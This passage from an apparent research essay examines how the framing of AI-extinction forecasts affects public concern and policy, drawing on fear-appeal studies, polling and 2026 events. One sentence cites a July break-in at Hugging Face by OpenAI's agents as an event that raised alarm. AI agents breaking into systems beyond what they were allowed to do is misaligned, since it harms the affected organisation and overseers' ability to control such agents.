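Many of the people in the first row objected to the comparison itself. One said it was "a little extreme to compare AI to nuclear war", and another that AI was "not nuclear war bad". Some might have accepted a statement that AI could be very dangerous if it made no comparison.

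The word "alongside" is ambiguous. It can mean that AI deserves as much attention as nuclear war, that it belongs in the same broad class of dangers, or only that governments should list it among the risks to work on. Someone could reject the first claim and accept the third, but the survey would count them as disagreeing with the whole statement.

The comparison probably didn't reduce support for the statement by much. The 36% who mentioned other priorities were about 11% of everyone surveyed. Even if removing the comparison had changed all their minds, which is very unlikely, agreement would have risen by no more than 11 percentage points. The comparison may also have won over other people by showing how severe the danger could be, but nobody asked those who agreed whether it had.

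Climate change came up often in the replies. One commenter on the post suggested that the statement's biggest problem was leaving out climate change, because this could make it seem right-wing. Another replied that including climate change could alienate people on the right, as well as people on the left who felt that this made climate change seem less important. Younger people were more likely than older people to say that other problems mattered more (43.3% against 27.8%). This would fit a concern about climate, but the finding was exploratory and came from a small sample.

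The word "extinction" might also put some people off. Several people who rejected it still worried about misuse of AI or wanted someone to monitor the technology. "Severe harm" would be easier for them to accept, but it would not convey what the signatories were warning about. Some people felt safe because AI isn't sentient, an inference that FrameWorks' definition seems to encourage.

Someone who dismisses AI risk for other reasons may mention nuclear war only because the statement did. Readers could also easily take the comparison to mean that extinction from AI is as likely as nuclear war, which the statement doesn't say. To test the comparison's effect, researchers could randomly show people the statement as published, with no comparison, or with climate change added, and then ask how likely they think the signatories consider extinction.

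### "Climate crisis" and "climate change"

Climate communicators have tried renaming the problem. In 2019 the Guardian told its journalists to prefer "climate emergency, crisis or breakdown" to "climate change", which it considered too gentle.

Stronger terms for climate change don't seem to worry people more. Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and colleagues (2024), in *Should we change the term we use for "climate change"?*, randomly assigned 5,137 US residents to answer questions using one of five terms. "Climate crisis" and "climate emergency" produced no more concern than the familiar "climate change" and "global warming", and "climate justice" produced the least. Feldman and Hart (2021), in *Upping the ante?*, used "crisis", "emergency" or "change" in news stories and found that the choice had little effect on readers' engagement with the issue, although "emergency" made the story seem slightly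 less credible.

An older experiment did find that terminology had a large effect. *"Global warming" or "climate change"?* (Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz, 2011) found that 60% of Republicans believed "climate change" was happening, but only 44% believed "global warming" was. Among Democrats, the figure was about 87% for both terms.

"Global warming" is more specific than "climate change". Someone who thinks the weather is getting stranger but not hotter could consistently believe in climate change but not global warming. Republicans had probably also heard the two terms from different politicians. "Crisis" adds urgency, but no new information for people who have already made up their minds about the climate.

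Many people know far less about AI than about the climate, so a new label could influence them more. "AI emergency" might seem informative to someone who doesn't otherwise know how serious the problem is. But people might also react as they did to "climate emergency" and trust the writer slightly less. Researchers could easily test this by changing only the label in a forecast.

### How far the topic outweighs the vocabulary

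Trippenbach and colleagues made the most direct comparison, varying both the theme of their messages and the tactic, such as stressing a risk, appealing to consensus or telling a story. The theme mattered more, and people preferred messages about jobs and children to those on other themes whichever tactic was used. But a tactic involves more than word choice, and the test measured only which messages people preferred.

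The other studies support the same conclusion. Articles about AI's risks or benefits changed opinions, while human-like verbs and the word "crisis" made little or no difference. But the articles should be expected to have a larger effect, because replacing an article about cures with one about surveillance changes nearly every sentence, while replacing "how they think" with "the mechanisms behind them" changes only a few words.

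Wording can also matter about as much as topic. In the pooled results from Sahn and colleagues, discussed at the start, readers of negative versions were 0.47 points more worried on a seven-point scale than readers of logically equivalent positive ones, a difference of about 8% of the scale's length. Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines changed beliefs about AI's capability by 6% or 7% of the length of their scale. The outcomes and comparison groups differ, so the comparison is rough, but it is enough to show that vocabulary sometimes matters.

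More plausibly, words matter when readers infer something from them. "20% live too far away" suggests the number is worse than it should be, and "unlikely" suggests the writer disagrees with someone. Most readers probably infer nothing about danger from "how they think", because people also talk this way about chess programs and satnavs.

Researchers could separate the effects of topic and vocabulary by writing four short forecasts with the same probability and date. Two would be about mass unemployment and two about loss of control, with one of each in plain language and one in alarming language. Randomly assigned readers would then say what probability they thought the forecaster meant and how worried they were. Together, the answers would show whether the alarming language had misled readers about the probability or only frightened them.

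Some changes in wording change which harm a forecast describes. The 5% median in Grace's survey, for example, was for extinction *or* permanent disempowerment. Headline writers often shorten this to "extinction", which is a narrower outcome. Some researchers may have been thinking mainly of a future in which people survive without any power, and readers can't tell from the 5% figure how many were.

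## Fear, hope and the prospect of a remedy

Two writers can give the same harm the same probability, yet one may dwell on how terrible it would be while the other explains what might prevent it. A fear appeal is a message that stresses a threat to change what people think or do. Psychologists have tested fear appeals since the 1950s, mostly in health campaigns, and still disagree about how well these appeals work.

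### Judging the threat, then the remedy

In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave high-school students talks about tooth decay that differed in how frightening they were. The mildest talk improved students' dental care the most, and the most frightening improved it the least. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the defensive reactions that Janis and Feshbach identified. Anxious people may stop paying attention, turn against the person giving the warning, or forget the message and play down the threat.

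The extended parallel process model, which Kim Witte published in 1992, tries to explain when people react like this and when they act on a warning. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* describes it as one of the most widely applied theories of fear appeals. As *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* explains, people assess the threat first and their ability to deal with it second. In full, the steps are:

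1. The reader judges how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they lose interest and the process ends there.
2. If the threat seems serious, the reader becomes afraid and considers whether anything can be done. This depends on whether the proposed response would work (response efficacy) and whether the reader could carry it out (self-efficacy).
3. If efficacy seems high enough, the reader tries to control the danger, usually by following the advice.
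4. If the threat seems to outweigh any possible response, the reader tries to control the fear instead. They might put the article down, or decide that the writer is exaggerating.

A smoker who reads about lung cancer can quit, but someone who reads about a 10% chance of losing control of AI can usually do no more than support a policy. Their sense of efficacy therefore depends on whether they think the policy would work and whether one more supporter would make any difference. If the model is right, a frightening AI forecast that offers no remedy should lead many readers to avoid the subject.

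### Does fear backfire?

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is the largest test of this prediction, a meta-analysis of 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In each experiment, some people received a frightening message and others received a less frightening one or none. The meta-analysis combined attitudes, intentions and behaviour into a single effect size, which is positive when people moved in the direction the message recommended.

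| Type of fear appeal | Samples | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 248 | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 |
| Includes a statement about efficacy | 92 | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| No statement about efficacy | 154 | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Recommends doing something once | 82 | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Recommends doing something repeatedly | 166 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| About the environment or society | 13 | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.45 |

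Messages that mentioned efficacy had about twice the effect of those that didn't, as Witte's model would suggest. But messages that didn't mention it still worked on average, which contradicts the stronger claim that they backfire.

The comparison is across different studies, so something other than efficacy could explain part of the gap. Some of the pooled experiments varied efficacy directly. In Wong and Cappella's experiment on smokers' intentions to quit, a frightening message had an effect of 0.81 when efficacy was high and almost zero when it was low. An earlier meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy, and found that a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Very few experiments met this standard, but they suggest that efficacy may matter more than the larger analysis shows.

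Making a moderately frightening message more frightening doesn't seem to help. In the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, highly frightening messages did no better than moderate ones (an effect of −0.05). But the confidence interval runs from −0.34 to 0.24, so a fairly large difference in either direction is possible.

Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that there are "no identified circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire. This means none of the categories they examined had a clearly negative average effect, but many individual messages could still have backfired. Their reported figures imply that the true effect varied from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 0.5. If the effects follow a bell curve around their average of 0.29, roughly a quarter are below zero.

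*Misinformation lingers in memory* describes one apparent case, an experiment in which Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed people images of sick children to make the risks of not vaccinating more obvious. The images strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

Critics also doubt that fear changes what people do. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that Kok and colleagues restarted the argument after 2015 by claiming that fear appeals work only in very rare cases, a claim that drew at least seven published replies. There is less evidence on behaviour than on attitudes. Among the 54 articles on vaccination in *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one study measured behaviour. It found that a frightening flipchart did not change how many people got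 a tetanus vaccine.

About four-fifths of the samples in the 2015 meta-analysis concerned health, where people can often protect themselves. The average of 0.24 for environmental and social topics is a closer match for AI, but it comes from only 13 samples.

### What gloomy climate messages change

The 63-country experiment by Vlasceanu and colleagues included a "doom and gloom" text, which said that anyone worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas was "barely scratching the surface" of the terrors possible within a young adult's lifetime. The control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

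The gloomy text made people more willing to share climate information, including those who mostly doubted climate change, but it seemed to reduce tree planting. On average, it did not noticeably lower support for climate policies, but it appeared to do so among people whose initial belief in climate change was below about 65 on a 100-point scale.

People agreed to share a separate post, which described cutting meat and dairy from two of three daily meals as "an easy way to fight" climate change. The gloomy text therefore made people more willing to pass on a simple remedy, much as Witte's model would predict.

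Planting trees was also a remedy, but for each tree people had to search a page of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Gloom may have made this effort seem futile, as Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest, but an appeal to work together and an exercise in writing to a future generation, neither of them gloomy, also seemed to reduce planting. Fatigue, as noted earlier, could explain all three results.

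Another group read about successful collective action, such as the international effort to restore the ozone layer. This raised support for climate policy, and raised belief in climate change even among sceptics. But nobody read both the gloomy text and the hopeful examples, so the experiment can't show whether a remedy changes how people respond to gloom.

People are poor at predicting which messages will change behaviour. When researchers asked academics and members of the public to predict the results for Americans, neither group did better on tree planting than simple rules such as assuming no effect. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a later comparison of climate messages, found that feedback on people's carbon footprints failed to motivate them, even though major environmental organisations promote it.

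The result for sceptics may be the most relevant to AI. A gloomy forecast might spread more widely but reduce support for AI policy among readers who already doubt the danger. But people have argued about climate change along political lines for decades, so AI sceptics may be easier to persuade than climate sceptics.

### Three articles about AI

Roniger tested emotional tone in texts about AI for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or one of three articles. All three explained that AI was advancing rapidly and could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by getting out of control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

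| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived existential risk from AI | Highest after the fear article, then the mixed one, then the hope one |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Higher than in the control group after all three, with no significant difference between them |
| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | Fear article had the strongest effect |
| Intention to look up AI risks or talk about them | Somewhat higher than in the control group after the fear and hope articles |

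The fear article had its clearest effect at the ends of the seven-point risk scale. Its readers were a third as likely as the control group to call existential risk from AI "extremely low", and 9% of them called it "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. Readers trusted it less than the other articles, which partly offset the effect of the fear it caused.

In the second row, average support for regulation was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the three articles could be due to chance. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 300 people, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 standard deviations or more. The experiment therefore doesn't show that hope builds more support than fear, or that the two are equally effective.

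Roniger also found that support for regulation was higher among people who felt more fear, those who thought regulation would work, and those who found the article credible. Readers of the hope article had more confidence that regulation would work and found it more credible as an article, which may have made up for their feeling less fear.

This part of the analysis is weaker than the comparison between groups, because Roniger did not randomly assign anyone to feel afraid or to believe that regulation works. People who already favour regulation may be more likely to think it would work. Similarly, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of survey data, links people's support for legal requirements on AI to whether they think current EU regulation is adequate, but can't show that this opinion causes their support.

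People who felt afraid were more likely to support a pause, while people who felt hopeful were less likely to. A reader who believes that researchers are already making AI safer may reasonably see less need for one. The same tone may therefore increase support for one policy and reduce it for another.

Roniger wrote all the articles herself to keep them comparable, but she used only one for each tone, so any other difference between them could have affected the results. The hope article also contained extra information about efforts to reduce the risk, so the study tested emphasis framing rather than tone alone. She acknowledges that she tested too many outcomes without strong hypotheses. The dissertation was unpublished when she shared the results. She did not ask readers how much risk they thought the writer believed there was, so it is unknown which article gave them the most accurate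 impression.

### Do reminders of death make people stop listening?

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that most people will dismiss a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" because it reminds them of their own death. They base this on terror management theory, which holds that people cope with the fear of death by defending their self-esteem and their view of the world.

In a 1989 experiment, Rosenblatt and colleagues asked 22 American judges to set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Judges who had first answered questions about their own death set an average bail of $455, compared with $50 for the others. The researchers concluded that thinking about death had made the judges defend their moral values more strongly. But none of the judges had to decide whether to believe a warning, so the result offers little support for the claim about AI.

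The basic effect has also failed to replicate. *Many Labs 4* (Klein et al., 2022) repeated another classic experiment with 1,550 people at 17 laboratories. Participants wrote about either their own death or watching television, then judged the writers of essays that praised or criticised the US. Writing about death made no detectable difference to their judgements, even at laboratories that had followed the original researchers' advice. Sætrevik and Sjåstad also found no effect in two preregistered experiments.

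Defenders of the theory replied that *Many Labs 4* did show an effect if the analysis left out laboratories with too few participants. A 2010 meta-analysis of 277 experiments also found a substantial average effect. However, most of those experiments came before preregistration was common, so unpublished failures could have inflated the average.

Even if the theory is correct, it doesn't straightforwardly predict that people will reject extinction warnings. Under the theory, as Tannenbaum and colleagues explain it, people first argue against a reminder of death but later respond by pursuing long-term goals such as a healthier life. A message that mentions death could therefore become more effective with time.

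The meta-analysis tested this using the 89 samples whose messages contained the word "death". When researchers measured the outcome on the same day, these messages had an average effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for messages without it. Tannenbaum and colleagues count this as no difference because the confidence intervals overlap, but that is a strict test, and comparing the two averages directly gives a p-value of about 0.02. Their regression analyses also found no difference, so this is only tentative evidence that mentioning death weakens a message at first. An effect of 0.16 would still mean that people moved slightly towards the message's advice.

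Studies of AI texts give more direct evidence that rejection is not widespread. Alexia Georgiadis (2023) of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such risks, showed 500 American and Dutch adults news articles or videos about the dangers of AI. One was a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

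Georgiadis's study had no control group, and some people may have given higher answers because they guessed its purpose. But in Roniger's experiment, readers of the fear article were only a third as likely as the control group to call the risk "extremely low". Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines also made people think AI was more capable of causing existential harm, and concern rose after every version of the stories in *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*. If most people dismissed such warnings, these results should have gone the other way.

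Trippenbach and colleagues discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion. They explain that nuclear war was easier to relate to because many viewers remembered the Second World War and everyone knew about Hiroshima. They may well be right, but their explanation suggests that unfamiliarity is a bigger obstacle than the reminder of death, since a film about nuclear war also reminds people that they could die. Either obstacle could explain why extinction messages ranked low in their test.

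### A remedy is also a forecast

A writer who ends every alarming AI forecast with "regulation can prevent this", as the research on efficacy might encourage, is adding another forecast that can also be wrong. It predicts what would happen if governments acted, and nobody has compared worlds with and without a law on advanced AI. In health campaigns, the solution usually has evidence behind it. Campaigners can promise that condoms greatly reduce the risk of HIV because researchers have measured this.

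It can also be true but misleading. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% without a licensing law and 4% with one, and sees a 30% chance that the law will pass. The overall chance is

0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 10% = 8.2%.

A writer could accurately report that licensing would cut the risk from 10% to 4%. But the licensing law will probably not pass, so readers who remember the 4% would think the risk was less than half what the forecaster expects.

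The 10% is ambiguous too. It may already allow for the chance that the law passes. In that case, if the law would still cut the risk by 60%, the risk is about 12.2% without the law and 4.9% with it. Readers can't tell whether this is the intended meaning unless the text states whether the headline probability already accounts for possible action.

Vague wording hides even larger differences. "Regulation can reduce the risk" is true whether a law would cut a 10% risk to 1% or to 9.9%. The first reduction would be an excellent reason to support the law, but the second might not justify the law's cost. A story can also imply that a remedy would work without saying so. Readers of the slowdown ending in *AI 2027* could easily conclude that slowing down would probably work, although its authors considered the race ending more likely.

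Leaving out a remedy can also mislead. If the forecaster in the example believes that licensing would cut the risk by more than half, a reader who sees only "a 10% chance of catastrophe" may wrongly conclude that nothing would help. Mentioning the licensing law would probably make that reader less worried, and some of that reassurance would be justified. Roniger's hope article similarly seems to have left readers less worried than her fear article did.

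Some forecasters don't know of a remedy they believe would work. Witte's model suggests that readers will avoid their message, but fear appeals without an efficacy statement still had an average effect of 0.21, which is a reason not to invent a remedy. These forecasters can be precise about what they don't know by writing "nobody has found a reliable way to prevent this" rather than "nothing can prevent this," which rules out a future remedy.

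## From public alarm to policy

For a forecast to bring about a licensing law through its readers, they have to support the law, care about it more than about most other issues, and put pressure on politicians, who then use their own judgement. Public alarm can fail to produce a law at any of these steps. Officials can also read the forecast themselves and act without waiting for the public.

### Support without priority

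By the spring of 2026, most Americans wanted more regulation of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65% thought the government had done too little. This view was held by 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. Even among the few people who expected AI's impact to be "very positive", 43% agreed. In an April survey of 2,702 registered voters, described in Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a majority preferred stricter rules even if these might cause the US to lose its lead over China.

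Few voters who expected AI to cause human extinction treated it as a priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but didn't rank AI that high, which leaves about 2% who did both. Roughly two-thirds of those who prioritised AI therefore did not think extinction was likely, and were presumably worried about something else.

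A voter could rank AI third and still care a great deal, so "don't care" is too strong. Some may also have told a pollster that extinction was "likely" without having thought much about it. But judging by the numbers, a forecast could convince many more people that AI will probably kill everyone and hardly change how they vote. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results for the magazine, worried that it would take a crisis to make the issue matter to people.

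### Three statements and three petitions

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested whether political messages about AI change what people demand and what they are willing to do. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy. Everyone except a control group read a short statement about automation, AI and the economy, attributed to a fictitious politician. The optimistic statement predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. A balanced statement called the future uncertain and combined the other two.

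Participants then said whether politicians should intervene, gave their reasons, and said whether they would sign one of three petitions on the website Change.org. In the control group, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign. The statements changed the answers by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses | Willing to sign any petition |
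|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement made people want intervention more but did not make them noticeably more willing to sign a petition. A petition may have seemed less necessary because the politician in the statement had already promised to protect workers. That promise also makes the first column harder to interpret, because readers may have responded to the proposed policies as well as to the forecast.

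Demand for intervention was also rather vague. Reading any of the statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution, education and constraints on big technology companies. Perhaps people who spend a few minutes thinking about AI and jobs become a little keener on most policies.

About 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% of participants did. The polling company made the researchers put the link at the very end of the survey, which probably lost some signatures but seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so the experiment can't show whether any statement changed how many people signed.

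Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation. Their results support this for the optimistic and balanced statements, but not for the pessimistic one, which is the closest to an alarming forecast. All three statements were about the economy, so people might react differently to a warning about extinction.

### How quickly a frame wears off

About two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the same people again and found no remaining differences in policy demands between the groups. If the groups were similar in size, this follow-up would very probably have detected the original effects if they had fully persisted, but it could easily have missed effects half as large. A US presidential election and the collapse of the German government took place between the two surveys, so people had heard many other political messages.

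Older framing research found similar fading. Druckman and Nelson (2003), in *Framing and Deliberation*, had people read articles that presented campaign finance reform as a matter of free speech or as a way to limit special interests. The articles changed opinions at first, but the effect was gone ten days later. It also disappeared among people who discussed the subject with others who had read the other article.

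Opposing frames can cancel each other out. In Chong and Druckman's *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), people who read a strong argument on each side held opinions close to those of people who had read neither. A weak argument did badly against a strong one, and repeating it didn't help much. Druckman's *Political Preference Formation* (2004) tested equivalency frames, including the disease problem. When people also saw the opposite wording, the framing effect mostly shrank or disappeared.

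The balanced statement in the AI experiment fits this pattern fairly well. If its optimistic and pessimistic halves had been equally influential, it would have raised demand for intervention by about 2.1 points and mentions of job losses by 4.6. The actual increases were 4.0 and 5.5. The pessimistic half may have had slightly more influence, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

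Chong and Druckman (2010) found in *Dynamic Public Opinion* that when people received opposing messages days or weeks apart, they generally followed the most recent one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who formed a firm opinion while reading were more likely to keep that opinion.

The wording of a single alarming forecast published months before a vote will therefore probably have little effect on its own, especially if opponents reply that regulation would let China win. But experiments on how these effects fade usually involve only one or two texts. They are weaker evidence about what happens when people see similar warnings every day, or when a forecast leads to a hearing or a draft bill that outlasts their alarm.

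### Officials are readers too

Wording can sway politicians too, even though they make policy for a living. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018) gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians' willingness to take risks depended strongly on whether the problem described gains or losses. Overall, they were at least as prone to such inconsistencies as ordinary citizens, and they stuck more closely than citizens did to whichever policy the researchers had labelled the status quo.

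Unelected experts have similar weaknesses. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, ran experiments with staff of the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development. Describing options as gains or losses affected the staff's choices, and they interpreted evidence in ways that suited their political views. In another experiment, discussing the problem with colleagues seemed to reduce some of these biases.

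Neither team asked about AI, and their participants made individual choices about invented problems. A minister deciding on AI hears from advisers, party colleagues and lobbyists who will describe the same risk in different words, and research on competing frames suggests that this should weaken the effect of any one wording. Even at full strength, loss wording could push a legislator either towards regulating AI or away from it. The result on the status quo may be more useful. If it carries over, legislators would be more likely to choose unrestricted development when a briefing treats it as the default than when the briefing treats safety testing as the default.

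Many officials also know little about AI, which could make them rely more on the wording they are given. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. In the combined results, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed.

Support for government regulation of AI among these officials rose from 56% to 74% between the two surveys, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. ChatGPT came out in between, and Hatz and colleagues think further big advances will likely bring further jumps in support, though they acknowledge that they can't rule out other causes. The rise still suggests that events can change officials' opinions much faster than any rewording in the experiments above.

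### The warnings of September 2026

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, from Axios, reports that Coxon's post was viewed over 110 million times. Hubinger personally estimated the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%.

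According to Axios, people inside an AI company can use a 10% p(doom) as "shorthand for enormous uncertainty" about an unprecedented technology, while people outside compare it with the risks they know. Axios gives the hypothetical example of Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe.

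This is a journalist's impression, not a measurement of what readers understood. It is plausible, because readers can easily mistake a personal estimate for a measured risk. But people who took Hubinger's words as an alarm may have understood him quite well, since he also wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". A passenger would still have a good reason to leave the plane after learning that Boeing's 10% was only a guess based on hardly any evidence.

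Readers were more likely to misunderstand the details. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) quotes Coxon as writing that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". "Could" doesn't give a probability, and the end of the decade is about four years away, whereas Hubinger's estimate was for the next ten years. Someone who saw both posts could easily conclude that Anthropic's experts expected extinction by 2030.

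### Polls before and after

The polls don't show a sudden change in general attitudes to AI. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society in a poll that ended on 20 September, up from 36% in August. The margin of error was 3 points. If the August poll was about as large, the margin for the difference is about 4 points, so there may have been no rise. The "new high" is also only the highest since March 2026, when the pollsters first asked the question.

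Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Quinnipiac University (2026) had found 55% in March, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

Public concern about AI in 2026 looks less unusual when compared with 2023. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the same share as in 2023. Gallup (2026) found that 39% thought AI does more harm than good, up from 31% the year before but close to the 40% in 2023.

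Questions about extinction give a more dramatic picture, but pollsters worded them differently:

| Poll in 2026 | What people thought | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico, September | There is at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds |
| Quinnipiac, September | At least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

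Someone who put the chance of extinction at 10% could consistently say that it wasn't likely, that there was a moderate chance of it and that they were concerned. A careless reader comparing answers to these different wordings could wrongly conclude that fear of extinction more than doubled over the summer. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) also reported an answer about probability as one about fear. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) went further, although a person can see a moderate chance of something without being terrified.

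Answers about policy also depended on the options offered. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was now so advanced that development should pause. When Quinnipiac University offered four options, only 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. Campaigners on opposing sides could therefore report either that half of Americans want a pause or that most don't want to stop.

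Worry about extinction may also be becoming more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity, compared with 61% and 44% in YouGov's latest poll. Another September survey, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. If this trend continues, extra alarm could raise average support for regulation but make it harder to pass a law that needs votes from both parties.

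### Why nobody can credit or blame the wording

Politicians responded in September. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, called senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were rules, including mandatory safeguards and testing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the leading companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. These were proposals and statements, not laws, and at least some might have come without Coxon's post.

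Too much else was happening to attribute any of this to wording. The Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents in July had given people a new reason to worry. AI companies were making their own case to the public and the government, and several chief executives met President Trump on 29 September. In the Reuters poll, 69% of people had followed news of companies calling for slower development. Midterm elections were due on 3 November, so candidates had a reason to talk about anything that bothered voters, and Americans were already unhappy about jobs, power bills and data centres.

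Hubinger's number wasn't new either. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop modern AI, had put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, Musk had gone as high as 20%, and Amodei had given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". None of these estimates had caused a comparable panic. This suggests that the resignation, the admission that there was no plan and the summer's events mattered more than the 10% figure. But AI was less capable when the earlier estimates were made, so the comparison doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

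Only a randomised comparison of wordings could have isolated their effect, and polls taken before and after the event are no substitute for one.

### The case for paying attention to small risks

Whether it is good for public alarm to reach officials depends partly on how likely a catastrophe has to be before it deserves their time. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that it need not be very likely, since the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

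Price compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Price suggests the risk of commercial flying as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. With around 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, that limit is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight. Hubinger's 10% is a million times higher, and even a sceptic's estimate of a 0.1% chance of extinction would be ten thousand times higher.

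The exact number therefore matters much less. The risk would be well above Price's threshold whether researchers' median is 5% or 10%, and even if the question format inflated it. He also thinks the burden of proof falls on people who want to dismiss the danger, just as emergency room doctors accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack.

One objection is that nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe. Price replies that *Challenger*'s engineers had no large trials to rely on either, and that officials often have to work with experts' rough judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. Another objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that anyone could demand action by describing a terrible enough outcome, however unlikely. Price accepts that this is a problem for tiny probabilities, but the probabilities experts give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny.

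His argument is a convincing reason to investigate the risk, but a weaker reason to pass any particular law. A false alarm in an emergency room leads to some unnecessary tests and a few lost hours, whereas a long pause in AI development could delay medical treatments that would have saved many lives. A badly designed law could also raise the risk of catastrophe, for example by letting less careful developers take the lead, and the same low threshold for taking a risk seriously would then apply to the law.

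### Are the warnings marketing?

Price was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks". The editorial complained that these narratives distract from present harms, a claim the headline experiments described earlier do not support. It also argued that talk of all-powerful machines benefits technology firms because it encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating them.

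Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, makes a subtler version of this argument. He accepts that the dangers may be real and the warnings sincere, but thinks the warnings still help sell the product. Customers may conclude that AI powerful enough to end civilisation can also handle everyday tasks such as email. The warnings also came at a convenient time for Anthropic, which was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a price that could value it at $2 trillion.

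Serazio gives no evidence that sincere warnings raised sales or share prices, though they can impress investors. In more than seventy AI commercials, he found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, which suggests that marketers prefer other messages. It would also be odd for a company's head of alignment science to promote its products by announcing that the company has no plan for controlling future ones.

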